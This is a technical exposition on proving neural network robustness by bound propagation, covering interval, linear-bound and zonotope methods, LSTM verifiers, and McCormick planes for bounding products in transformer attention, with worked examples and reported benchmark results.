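# Verifying Transformers by Bound Propagation

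## What it means to verify a transformer

Neural network verification means trying to prove by calculation that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set. A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. The set typically contains everything within a small distance of one example, and the goal is typically to prove that the network's classification stays the same throughout the set. Interest in verification grew after researchers found adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that flip a classifier's answer.

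Bound propagation is one way to get a proof. It starts from limits on the inputs, uses them to derive limits on the values of the first layer's neurons, and continues layer by layer to the outputs. The technique was well established for simple feed-forward networks by 2018, but extending it to transformers took longer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that large language models now use, for machine translation. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first transformer verifier and applied it to sentiment classifiers with one to three layers.

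### One encoder layer

A transformer splits its input into $n$ tokens (words or word pieces, for text) and represents each token by a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. An encoder, the type of transformer most common in classification, passes these vectors through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The formulas below are written for one position at a time, as in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the vectors that enter the layer.

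Attention first multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$. The softmax function turns the scores in each row into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of all the values:

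$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j.$$

A layer runs several such heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads of width 64 in layers of width 512. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies them by a further matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector that came in. This addition is the residual connection. Layer normalisation (LN) follows:

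$$c_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_i + W_O[o_i^{(1)}; \dots; o_i^{(H)}]\big), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon_0}} + b.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Last comes the feed-forward part, two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) with a ReLU between them. ReLU is the function $\max(0, z)$. A second residual connection and a second normalisation complete the layer:

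$$x_i' = \mathrm{LN}\big(c_i + W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 c_i + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The details vary between transformers. GPT-2, for instance, normalises before each part instead of after it, and lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A classifier adds a final map from the last layer's vectors to one score per class.

### The margin and its lower bound

Suppose a classifier has correctly labelled a film review as positive. Shi and colleagues pick a set $P$ of word positions and let the embeddings there move by up to $\epsilon$, while all other embeddings stay where they are. This gives the perturbation set

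$$\mathbb{S}_\epsilon = \{X : \|x_i - x_i^0\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{for } i \in P, \quad x_i = x_i^0 \ \text{for } i \notin P\},$$

where $x_i^0$ is the original embedding. The norm $p$ sets the shape: $p = 2$ gives an ordinary ball, and $p = \infty$ gives a box in which every coordinate moves independently. (Most points in such a ball are not the embedding of any word.) The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, and verification asks for its smallest value:

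$$\delta_\epsilon = \min_{X \in \mathbb{S}_\epsilon} \big( y_{\text{correct}}(X) - y_{\text{rival}}(X) \big).$$

If $\delta_\epsilon > 0$, no input in the set can change the prediction to the rival class. With more than two classes, each rival requires its own minimisation, and the verifier must prove that every minimum is positive.

Finding $\delta_\epsilon$ exactly is NP-hard even for a plain ReLU network, so no algorithm is expected to be fast in every case. Bound propagation instead computes a guaranteed lower bound, $\delta^L_\epsilon$. If $\delta^L_\epsilon$ is positive, $\delta_\epsilon$ must be positive too, which completes the proof. A negative $\delta^L_\epsilon$ is inconclusive. If the verifier returns $-3$, the true minimum may be $-3$, or it may be $+2$ with a bound too loose to show it. Proving that the model is not robust requires a concrete input that changes the prediction.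 Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, points out that existing attention verifiers do not guarantee how close their bounds are to the true worst case. A user with a weak certificate therefore cannot tell whether the bounds are loose or the model itself is not robust.

A verifier is sound if every property it claims to prove is true, and complete if it also proves every true property, given enough time. Complete verifiers are slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, a complete verifier, takes several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one example in a network with 300 neurons. Their incomplete method, CROWN, computed a lower bound on the size of such a perturbation for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor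 core.

To be sound in practice, a verifier must also account for rounding. A bound that is valid in real arithmetic can be slightly wrong when computed in floating-point arithmetic. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, addressed this in their verifier DeepZ by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up at every step. They note that Fast-Lin, a competing method at the time, lacked this protection.

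Papers in this field mainly report two measures of success, certified radius and certified accuracy. The certified radius is the largest $\epsilon$ at which the verifier still proves the prediction unchanged, usually found by binary search. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that its verifier, DeepT, achieves average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a fixed $\epsilon$. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) evaluates its attention verifier by certified rates of this kind on small image classifiers. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without its $\epsilon$. On one robustly trained convolutional network for handwritten digits, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties it tried at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3.

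Neither measure shows how much robustness the verifier failed to certify. To estimate this, researchers compare the certified radius with an attack bound, the smallest perturbation they can find that changes the prediction. The true robust radius lies between the two. Shi and colleagues obtained attack bounds by trying every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and keeping the nearest one that changed the prediction. For a one-layer model on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the certified radius averaged 0.454 and the attack bound 0.658 when one word's embedding could move within a Euclidean ball. Part of that gap may come from the attack, because it tries only real words, and a closer point that matches no word's embedding might also change the prediction.

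### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

Three ways of writing down limits recur throughout the literature, and a network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x + 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 1.5.$$

Let $m$ be the margin, $x = 0$ the original example and $-2 \le x \le 2$ the perturbation set. Because $x + 1$ exceeds $x$, the first neuron is never smaller than the second. Therefore $m$ is at least 1.5 for this perturbation set and any other.

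Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To compute the lower bound of an affine step, IBP uses each input's lower bound where the weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative. Here $x + 1$ lies in $[-1, 3]$, so $h_1$ lies in $[0, 3]$, and $h_2$ lies in $[0, 2]$. The lower bound on the margin is $0 - 2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, so the proof fails.

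That value of $-0.5$ requires both $h_1 = 0$, which happens only when $x \le -1$, and $h_2 = 2$, which happens only when $x = 2$. The two stored ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an even simpler example. A network that computes $-x$ and then adds $x$ always outputs 0, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ interval arithmetic gives the range $[-1, 1]$.

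**Linear bounds.** CROWN keeps the dependence on $x$ by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The verifier starts from the output and substitutes these lines for the neurons, choosing by sign. Since $h_2$ enters the margin with a minus sign, it needs its upper line, $h_2 \le 0.5x + 1$. The other neuron needs a lower line, and the rule of Shi and colleagues (take $\alpha = 1$ when $u \ge |l|$, otherwise $\alpha = 0$) gives $h_1 \ge x + 1$. Together,

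$$m \;\ge\; (x + 1) - (0.5x + 1) + 1.5 \;=\; 0.5x + 1.5.$$

At $x = -2$ this comes to 0.5, which is positive, so the property holds. The bound improves on intervals because the terms in $x$ now partly cancel. The last step needs no search in larger networks either, because the minimum of $w \cdot x + b$ over an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x^0$ is $w \cdot x^0 + b - \epsilon \|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

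The slope $\alpha$ can be chosen freely, and the choice affects the bound. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ for the first neuron makes the terms in $x$ cancel, which raises the bound to 1.0. A later variant, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

**Zonotopes.** A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each free to vary between $-1$ and $1$. Neurons that depend on the same source of uncertainty share its symbol. The input here is $x = 2\eta_1$. Affine steps act on the coefficients directly and lose nothing. At a ReLU whose input can take either sign, Singh and colleagues multiply the expression by $\lambda = u/(u - l)$, then add the constant $\mu = -ul/(2(u - l))$ and a fresh noise symbol with coefficient $\mu$ to cover the error:

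$$h_1 = 1.125 + 1.5\eta_1 + 0.375\eta_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.5 + \eta_1 + 0.5\eta_3,$$

$$m = 2.125 + 0.5\eta_1 + 0.375\eta_2 - 0.5\eta_3.$$

The smallest value of $m$ is $2.125 - 1.375 = 0.75$, so this is also a proof. However, the zonotope's lower bound on $h_1$ is $-0.75$, which is looser than the interval's bound of 0, since a ReLU cannot output a negative number.

| Method | Lower bound on $m$ for $-2 \le x \le 2$ | Radius around $x = 0$ below which the proof succeeds |
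|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 1$ for $h_1$ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | about 3.3 |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha = 0.5$ for $h_1$ | 1.0 | 4 |
| True value | 1.5 | no limit |

The order of the middle rows is specific to this network. The last column shows that a certified radius can understate robustness, since all four verifiers report a finite radius even though no perturbation of any size changes this network's prediction.

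Branch-and-bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into smaller cases, bounding each separately, and splitting again wherever the proof still fails. One split at $x = 0$ is enough here. To the left, $h_2 = 0$ and $m \ge 1.5$, and to the right, both neurons output their inputs unchanged, so $m = 2.5$.

### What attention adds

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer differs from this small network only in its size and the normalisation around it. Every product in the feed-forward part has a learned weight as one factor, and that weight stays fixed while the input varies. Shi and colleagues identify two features of attention that break this pattern.

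The first difficulty is called cross-nonlinearity. A score multiplies a query by a key, and both change when the input changes. Softmax then divides one uncertain number by another, and the weighted sum multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. Tracking which inputs these quantities share no longer makes the step exact. Suppose a query and a key both equal the same number $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. Their product $t^2$ lies between 0 and 1, but intervals give $[-1, 1]$. Neither a linear bound nor a zonotope can follow the curve exactly, so a verifier has to enclose the product between planes and accept some looseness. Ataei's results indicate how much difficulty this product adds. For a single head with a fixed query, and keys and values that vary in boxes, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. When the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard even with only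 two tokens.

The second feature is cross-position dependency. In an encoder, every output position of an attention layer depends on every input position, so if one word is perturbed, the vectors at all $n$ positions are uncertain after a single layer. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, is easier to verify in this respect because each step depends only on the current input and the previous state. For a transformer, a verifier that writes linear bounds for each position in terms of all positions in an earlier layer needs a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions, which means 1,024 matrices for a sentence of 32 tokens and a million for a passage of 1,000.

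## Recurrent networks, where products of uncertain quantities were first bounded

Verifiers had to bound products of uncertain quantities before anyone tried to verify a transformer, because the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which became the standard recurrent network, contains them. At each step, a recurrent network updates its hidden state, a vector that summarises the sequence so far. In the simplest kind, the vanilla recurrent network, each step applies an affine map followed by a tanh, so every product has a fixed weight as one factor. An LSTM also multiplies computed quantities by one another.

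### Three products in every step

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. At step $t$, four affine maps take in the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state:

$$\hat f_t = W_f[x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_f,$$

with $\hat\imath_t$, $\hat g_t$ and $\hat o_t$ computed in the same way from their own weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$ turns three of these into gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The update is then

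$$c_t = \underbrace{\sigma(\hat f_t) \odot c_{t-1}}_{\text{old content kept}} + \underbrace{\sigma(\hat\imath_t) \odot \tanh(\hat g_t)}_{\text{new content added}}, \qquad h_t = \underbrace{\sigma(\hat o_t) \odot \tanh(c_t)}_{\text{content passed on}}.$$

Each brace marks a product. If an attacker changes only the first word of a sentence, both $h_1$ and $c_1$ become uncertain, and from the second step on, all three products have two uncertain factors. Their results then enter the gates and the cell state of the next step. An LSTM with 32 units performs 672 such products over seven steps.

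In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) called this coupling cross-nonlinearity, the term that Shi and colleagues later used for attention. The verifier must bound two kinds of product, $\sigma(v)z$ and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$. If $v$ and $z$ each have a known range, the pair $(v, z)$ lies in a rectangle, and the product forms a curved surface over it. The verifier needs one plane above this surface and one below it.

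Planes can bound these products more tightly than intervals. For example, when $v$ and $z$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, interval arithmetic places $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ between $-0.56$ and $0.56$, a gap of 1.11. The planes $0.38z - 0.183$ and $0.38z + 0.183$ also enclose the surface, with a gap of only 0.37. Good planes are easy to find here because the rectangle is symmetric. In general, the best planes for these products have no closed-form solution, and researchers have tried several ways of finding good ones.

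### Three ways to find the planes

POPQORN finds the three coefficients of each plane $\alpha v + \beta z + \gamma$ by gradient descent. The verifier then substitutes backwards from an output score, as CROWN does. It replaces each product $\sigma(\hat o)\tanh(c)$ with one of its planes, does the same for the two products inside $c$, and replaces $\hat f$, $\hat\imath$, $\hat g$ and $\hat o$ with their definitions. This leaves a linear function of the current input, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state, and the verifier repeats the procedure until only inputs remain. It finds the ranges for $v$ and $z$ at each step by similar substitutions from the intermediate quantities.

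Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on images of handwritten digits, which they cut into slices and fed to the network one slice per step. For LSTMs with 32 units, with every pixel free to move by up to $\epsilon$, they report these averages:

| Steps | Certified radius | Attack bound | Attack bound ÷ certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

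Certifying 1,000 images took about four hours on 16 graphics processors for the LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14. It takes this long because the method runs a separate search for every plane.

**Zonotopes.** Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, replaced the search with formulas. A zonotope has only one set of coefficients, so the upper and lower planes must be parallel. If they are $Av + Bz + C_1$ below and $Av + Bz + C_2$ above, the product becomes

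$$Av + Bz + \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2 - C_1}{2}\,\eta_{\text{new}},$$

where the fresh noise symbol $\eta_{\text{new}}$ covers the gap. Du and colleagues derive $A$, $B$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ for nine cases of $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ and three of $\sigma(v)z$, depending on where the ranges lie. They also tried a cheaper version that relaxes the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately, which introduces three errors instead of one. For an LSTM with seven steps, this version cut the running time from 91 minutes to 21, but the certified radius fell from 0.0056 to 0.0031.

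Their comparison with POPQORN, again on handwritten digits and LSTMs with 32 units, lets one step of the sequence change at a time and keeps the smallest radius:

| Steps | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 47 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 552 | 29 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 | 91 |

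Cert-RNN is 17 to 19 times faster than POPQORN throughout. Its radii are about 20% larger for one or two steps but only 2% to 4% larger for four or seven. Du and colleagues credit the larger radii to the zonotope, which tracks how variables vary together, and they describe POPQORN as interval arithmetic. That description seems wrong, since POPQORN's bounds are linear functions of the inputs and also track how variables vary together. The larger radii more likely come from tighter relaxations of the individual operations.

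Cert-RNN could also handle short texts, but it was slow. On film reviews averaging 22 words, it certified an average radius of 0.0080 around one word's embedding for an LSTM with 32 units, which took 41 hours. POPQORN took more than 24 hours for a single word.

**Sampling and linear programming.** Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, fit each plane to sampled points. Their verifier, PROVER, draws 100 points $(v_k, z_k)$ from the rectangle and solves a linear program for the lower plane of a product $f$:

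$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_k \big( f(v_k, z_k) - (A v_k + B z_k + C) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A v_k + B z_k + C \le f(v_k, z_k) \ \text{for all } k.$$

The plane stays below the surface at the sampled points but may cut through it elsewhere, which would make the verifier unsound. PROVER therefore finds the largest violation over the entire rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount. The violation peaks at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives vanish. For $f = \sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, the interior condition reduces to a quartic equation in $s = \sigma(v)$,

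$$s^4 - (2 + B)s^3 + (1 + 2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0,$$

so the verifier has only a handful of points to check. For $\sigma(v)z$ there are no interior candidates at all.

The plane that best fits a surface may not give the best bound on the margin. PROVER's refinement step therefore splits the rectangle along its diagonals into four triangles and fits another plane to samples from each triangle, though every plane must still be valid over the whole rectangle. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also valid, so PROVER adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of ReLU bounds. On a two-layer LSTM with four steps, at $\epsilon = 0.013$, refinement increased the share of correctly classified digits that PROVER certified from 39% to 89%.

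Ryou and colleagues timed all three options on an LSTM with seven steps and 32 units, with the first slice uncertain. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 65 with single planes and 348 with refinement. Both PROVER versions also certified larger radii than POPQORN at every step. Some of this advantage may come from the final test, where PROVER bounds the difference between the correct class's score and the rival's directly. As published, POPQORN and Cert-RNN instead compare the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of the rival, even when no single input produces both.

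PROVER also certified speech classifiers. Squares and logarithms first extract the frequencies from a recording, so the verifier must also bound these operations. When Ryou and colleagues bounded them with intervals instead of linear functions, the share of spoken digits certified with single planes fell from 70% to 20% for noise 80 decibels below the signal's peak. On a harder task with 35 spoken words, the refined verifier certified 46% of recordings for noise 100 decibels below the peak, which is one hundred-thousandth of the peak's amplitude.

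### How error accumulates over time steps

Every relaxation adds some error, which an LSTM passes to the next step in two ways. The cell state carries it through the forget gate, almost undiminished when the gate value is near 1, and the hidden state carries it into all four affine maps. The error also makes later relaxations looser, because a wider range for $v$ or $z$ means a larger rectangle, over which a plane fits the curved surface less closely. For small rectangles, doubling both sides roughly quadruples the gap between the best planes.

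POPQORN's results on handwritten digits fit this account. Every pixel can move by the same amount, so the perturbation set does not depend on how many slices the image is cut into. Between 4 and 14 steps, the certified radius halves while the attack bound rises. The comparison is not exact because each row of the table comes from a different trained network, but if the longer networks were more fragile, the attack should succeed with smaller perturbations, and it needs larger ones. Vanilla recurrent networks show a similar trend in the same experiments, with the ratio of attack bound to certified radius growing from 13 to 35, so relaxing tanh is enough on its own to make error accumulate.

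How much the products add is less clear. Du and colleagues certified radii 2.6 to 3.7 times larger for vanilla networks than for LSTMs on three text datasets, and they suspect that LSTMs amplify the error from multiplication at each step. But in their digit results, the LSTM has the larger radius at seven steps and 32 units (0.0056 against 0.0037). Without attack bounds, we also can't tell whether smaller radii come from loose bounds or from less robust networks.

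Ko and colleagues and Ryou and colleagues both found smaller certified radii for perturbations of early steps than for perturbations of late ones, and the cause is ambiguous in the same way. Ko and colleagues, who worked with the pen strokes of digits, attribute the difference to the classifier, because early points influence the shape of everything drawn after them. Ryou and colleagues attribute it to the verifier, because error from the first step passes through all the later relaxations while error from the last step passes through very few. Both effects may be present, and attacking each step separately would help to tell them apart.

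Refinement slows the accumulation but does not stop it. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, increasing the number of steps from four to seven lowered PROVER's certified share from 89% to 56% with single planes and from 91% to 63% with refinement. Increasing the number of LSTM layers from one to three lowered the share from 89% to 65% with single planes, but raised it slightly with refinement, from 91% to 95%. Ryou and colleagues suggest that it rose because extra layers give the optimiser more weights to adjust.

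In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) avoid working through the network one time step at a time. They look for an invariant, a property of the hidden state that holds at every step, and use it to reduce the recurrent problem to non-recurrent ones. Ryou and colleagues point out that the method handles only vanilla networks, so it does not cover products of uncertain quantities.

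### Recent recurrent verifiers

Work since 2025 has improved the planes and the refinement without changing the approach. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose planes that are close together at the centre of the rectangle and penalise steep ones. With single planes at $\epsilon = 0.012$, their verifier, DeepPrism, certified 83% of digits for four steps and one layer, compared with 45% for PROVER, and 53% for seven steps, compared with 14% for PROVER. On the speech task with 35 words, it gained at most two percentage points.

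Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to DeepPrism solving for both planes together. But their objective is the sum of one part for the upper plane and one for the lower, and the constraints separate in the same way, so solving for each plane alone would give the same answer. The penalty on steepness is a more plausible cause. They also find that the advantage over PROVER mostly disappears once both verifiers combine several planes. Splitting the rectangle more finely still helps in that case. At $\epsilon = 0.020$ on a two-layer network, going from 4 triangles to 16 smaller rectangles raised DeepPrism's certified share from 20% to 64% and its time from 22 to 38 seconds.

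Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, apply a form of branch-and-bound to recurrent networks. They split neuron ranges that cross zero, which allows much tighter bounds for tanh and sigmoid as well as ReLU. Splitting at every step of a long sequence would create too many cases, so they rank the hidden states by their contribution to the property and split only at the most important steps. They report more successful proofs with splitting than without, but splitting also adds running time, by different amounts for ReLU and tanh networks.

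### What carried over to attention

Transformer verifiers still use the main technique, which is to bound each product between planes over a rectangle. Ryou and colleagues expected their method of fitting planes to extend to transformers.

Attention has too many products, however, for a separate search on each to be practical. An attention layer of the original transformer's width, applied to 32 tokens, multiplies about a million pairs of uncertain numbers, half of them in the scores and half in the weighted sums. Ryou and colleagues measured roughly 3 seconds per product for POPQORN and 0.1 for PROVER with single planes. At those speeds, one such layer would take POPQORN more than a month and PROVER more than a day. More parallel hardware would shorten these times, but attention verifiers use closed-form planes instead, which exist because a plain product is a simpler surface than $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$.

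The LSTM's chain structure did not carry over to transformers either, because attention makes positions depend on one another. But a transformer's chain of relaxations does not grow with sentence length. In a 30-word sentence, the first word goes through 30 rounds of relaxation before reaching an LSTM's output, but only three layers in a three-layer transformer, each of which multiplies uncertain quantities from every pair of positions.

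## Bounding the product of two uncertain numbers

A few lines of algebra give the lower and upper planes for a product $xy$ over the rectangle $l_x \le x \le u_x$, $l_y \le y \le u_y$, so no search is needed.

### Four planes from four signs

Inside the rectangle, the differences $x - l_x$, $u_x - x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$ are never negative, so no product of two of them is negative either. Multiplying out four such products gives two lower planes and two upper ones:

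$$
\begin{aligned}
(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0 \quad&\Rightarrow\quad xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y && (L_1)\\
(u_x - x)(u_y - y) \ge 0 \quad&\Rightarrow\quad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y && (L_2)\\
(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0 \quad&\Rightarrow\quad xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y && (U_1)\\
(u_x - x)(y - l_y) \ge 0 \quad&\Rightarrow\quad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y && (U_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

Optimisation researchers call these inequalities the McCormick envelope. Shi and colleagues use $L_1$ and $U_1$ in their verifier, CROWN-BaF, and say in an appendix that the other pair is equally good.

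The gap between the surface and a plane is the product that the plane came from. For $L_1$ it is $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$, which is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the corner opposite the one where they meet. Let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be the half-widths of the two ranges. If $(x, y)$ is equally likely to be anywhere in the rectangle, $x - l_x$ averages $r_x$ and $y - l_y$ averages $r_y$, so the mean gap is $r_x r_y$. The largest gap is $4 r_x r_y$. Both values are the same for the other three planes.

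No plane has a smaller mean gap. The average of a plane over a rectangle is its height at the centre, which is halfway between its heights at any two opposite corners. At the corners $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$, a valid lower plane cannot be higher than $xy$ itself. Its average is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(l_x u_y + u_x l_y) = c_x c_y - r_x r_y.$$

Since $xy$ averages $c_x c_y$, the mean gap is at least $r_x r_y$. Shi and colleagues give a longer proof of this, which maximises the volume under the plane. Their proof uses the fact that the difference between $xy$ and a plane always reaches its minimum at a corner, so checking the four corners is enough to show that a plane is valid.

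That shortcut fails for a quotient $x/y$ because the minimum can lie inside the rectangle. For the division in softmax, Shi and colleagues therefore first bound $1/y$, then apply the product planes to $x$ and $1/y$.

### Adding up a dot product

For an attention score, the verifier bounds each of the $d_k$ products of a query entry and a key entry with its own planes and adds the planes together. The mean gaps add up too:

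$$\text{mean gap of } s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m=1}^{d_k} r_{q,m}\, r_{k,m}.$$

If every entry has the same half-width $r$, this comes to $\sqrt{d_k}\, r^2$. A head of width 64, as in the original transformer, has a mean gap of 0.08 for $r = 0.1$ and 2 for $r = 0.5$. An error of 2 in one score changes the ratio of its attention weight to any other in the row by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

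Interval bounds are much looser than the planes when the ranges are narrow. If a query entry and a key entry both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the interval lower bound on their product is 0.81, which is 0.19 below the average product, while the planes are on average only 0.01 away from the product. Halving both ranges roughly halves the interval's gap but divides the planes' gap by four. The planes are tighter because they keep most of the variation as a linear function of the query and the key, and later steps may be able to cancel that variation.

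The weighted sum of values has the same form, with attention weights in place of queries and values in place of keys. Shi and colleagues bound it with the same planes. The sum has $n$ products, one per token, and is not divided by a square root. But each attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so the half-width of its interval is at most 0.5.

### A worked example

Let a query entry and a key entry depend on the same input $t$:

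$$q = 2 + t, \qquad k = t, \qquad -1 \le t \le 1.$$

Their product is $2t + t^2$, which ranges from $-1$ to 3. Intervals place $q$ in $[1, 3]$ and $k$ in $[-1, 1]$, so they give $[-3, 3]$. Substituting $q$ and $k$ into the two lower planes gives

$$L_1: \; -q + k + 1 = -1, \qquad\qquad L_2: \; q + 3k - 3 = 4t - 1.$$

The first plane gives a lower bound of $-1$ on the product, which is the exact minimum. The second gives only $-5$, which is looser than the interval bound. Both planes have a mean gap of 1 because both half-widths are 1. The two upper planes happen to coincide at $2t + 1$ after the substitution and give the exact maximum of 3.

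### Multiplying zonotopes

Zonotopes rest on affine arithmetic, an extension of interval arithmetic that *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (2009) describes. Multiplication in this arithmetic produces terms that a zonotope cannot hold. For $x = c_x + \sum_i f_i \eta_i$ and $y = c_y + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$,

$$xy = c_x c_y + \sum_i (c_x g_i + c_y f_i)\,\eta_i + \Big(\sum_i f_i \eta_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j g_j \eta_j\Big).$$

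The first two parts already have the right form. The verifier has to enclose the last part, the remainder, in a range and cover that range with a new noise symbol.

A fast rule bounds each factor of the remainder separately. The first factor has absolute value at most $\sum_i |f_i| = r_x$ and the second at most $r_y$, so the remainder lies between $-r_x r_y$ and $r_x r_y$. In the example, the remainder is $t^2$ and this rule puts it in $[-1, 1]$. The plane halfway between $L_1$ and $L_2$ and the plane halfway between $U_1$ and $U_2$ give the same bounds.

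A more precise rule multiplies out the remainder and uses the fact that a square cannot be negative:

$$\sum_i f_i g_i\, \underbrace{\eta_i^2}_{\in [0, 1]} \;+\; \sum_{i<j} (f_i g_j + f_j g_i)\, \underbrace{\eta_i \eta_j}_{\in [-1, 1]}.$$

This puts $t^2$ in its true range, $[0, 1]$, and the product becomes $0.5 + 2\eta_1 + 0.5\eta_2$, with a range of $[-2, 3]$ instead of $[-3, 3]$. For a dot product, the verifier can also sum each pair's coefficients over all $d_k$ coordinates before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative terms cancel. Working with pairs takes more computation, because $N$ noise symbols form about $N^2/2$ pairs, while the fast rule needs only two sums of $N$ terms.

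DeepT, the verifier from *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, handles attention with the Multi-norm Zonotope, a new kind of set designed for perturbations with a limited $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm. If the noise symbols form a vector $\phi$ of Euclidean length at most 1, the remainder $(f \cdot \phi)(g \cdot \phi)$ is at most $\|f\|_2 \|g\|_2$ in absolute value. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose the unit ball containing $\phi$ in a box, which loosens the bound to $\|f\|_1 \|g\|_1$. With 256 symbols and equal coefficients, the $\ell_1$ bound is 256 times the $\ell_2$ bound. The exact range of the remainder over the ball is from $\tfrac{1}{2}(f \cdot g - \|f\|_2\|g\|_2)$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(f \cdot g + \|f\|_2\|g\|_2)$, which is half as wide as the range given by the $\ell_2$ bound.

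It is less clear whether zonotopes give better certificates than planes. DeepT's 28-fold gain in average certified radius suggests that they do. But *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepT as more efficient than the planes of Shi and colleagues with backward propagation, and no better in its verification results. Both statements could be true, because the same planes give different radii depending on how the verifier propagates them through the network.

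### Why equal gaps give unequal proofs

A verifier rarely needs the minimum of a single product. The margin combines many products with terms that bypass them, for instance through the residual connection. Suppose the margin in the example contains the product plus some multiple of $t$. The lower bounds are then as follows:

| Quantity | $L_1$ | Halfway plane or fast zonotope | $L_2$ | Precise zonotope | True minimum |
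|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $qk$ | −1 | −3 | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| $qk - 2t$ | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| $qk - 4t$ | −5 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The three planes have the same mean gap, but each is the best plane in one row. A plane's average over the rectangle is its height at the centre, so the three planes also have the same height there. They differ only in slope, and the best slope is the one that cancels the other terms in $t$.

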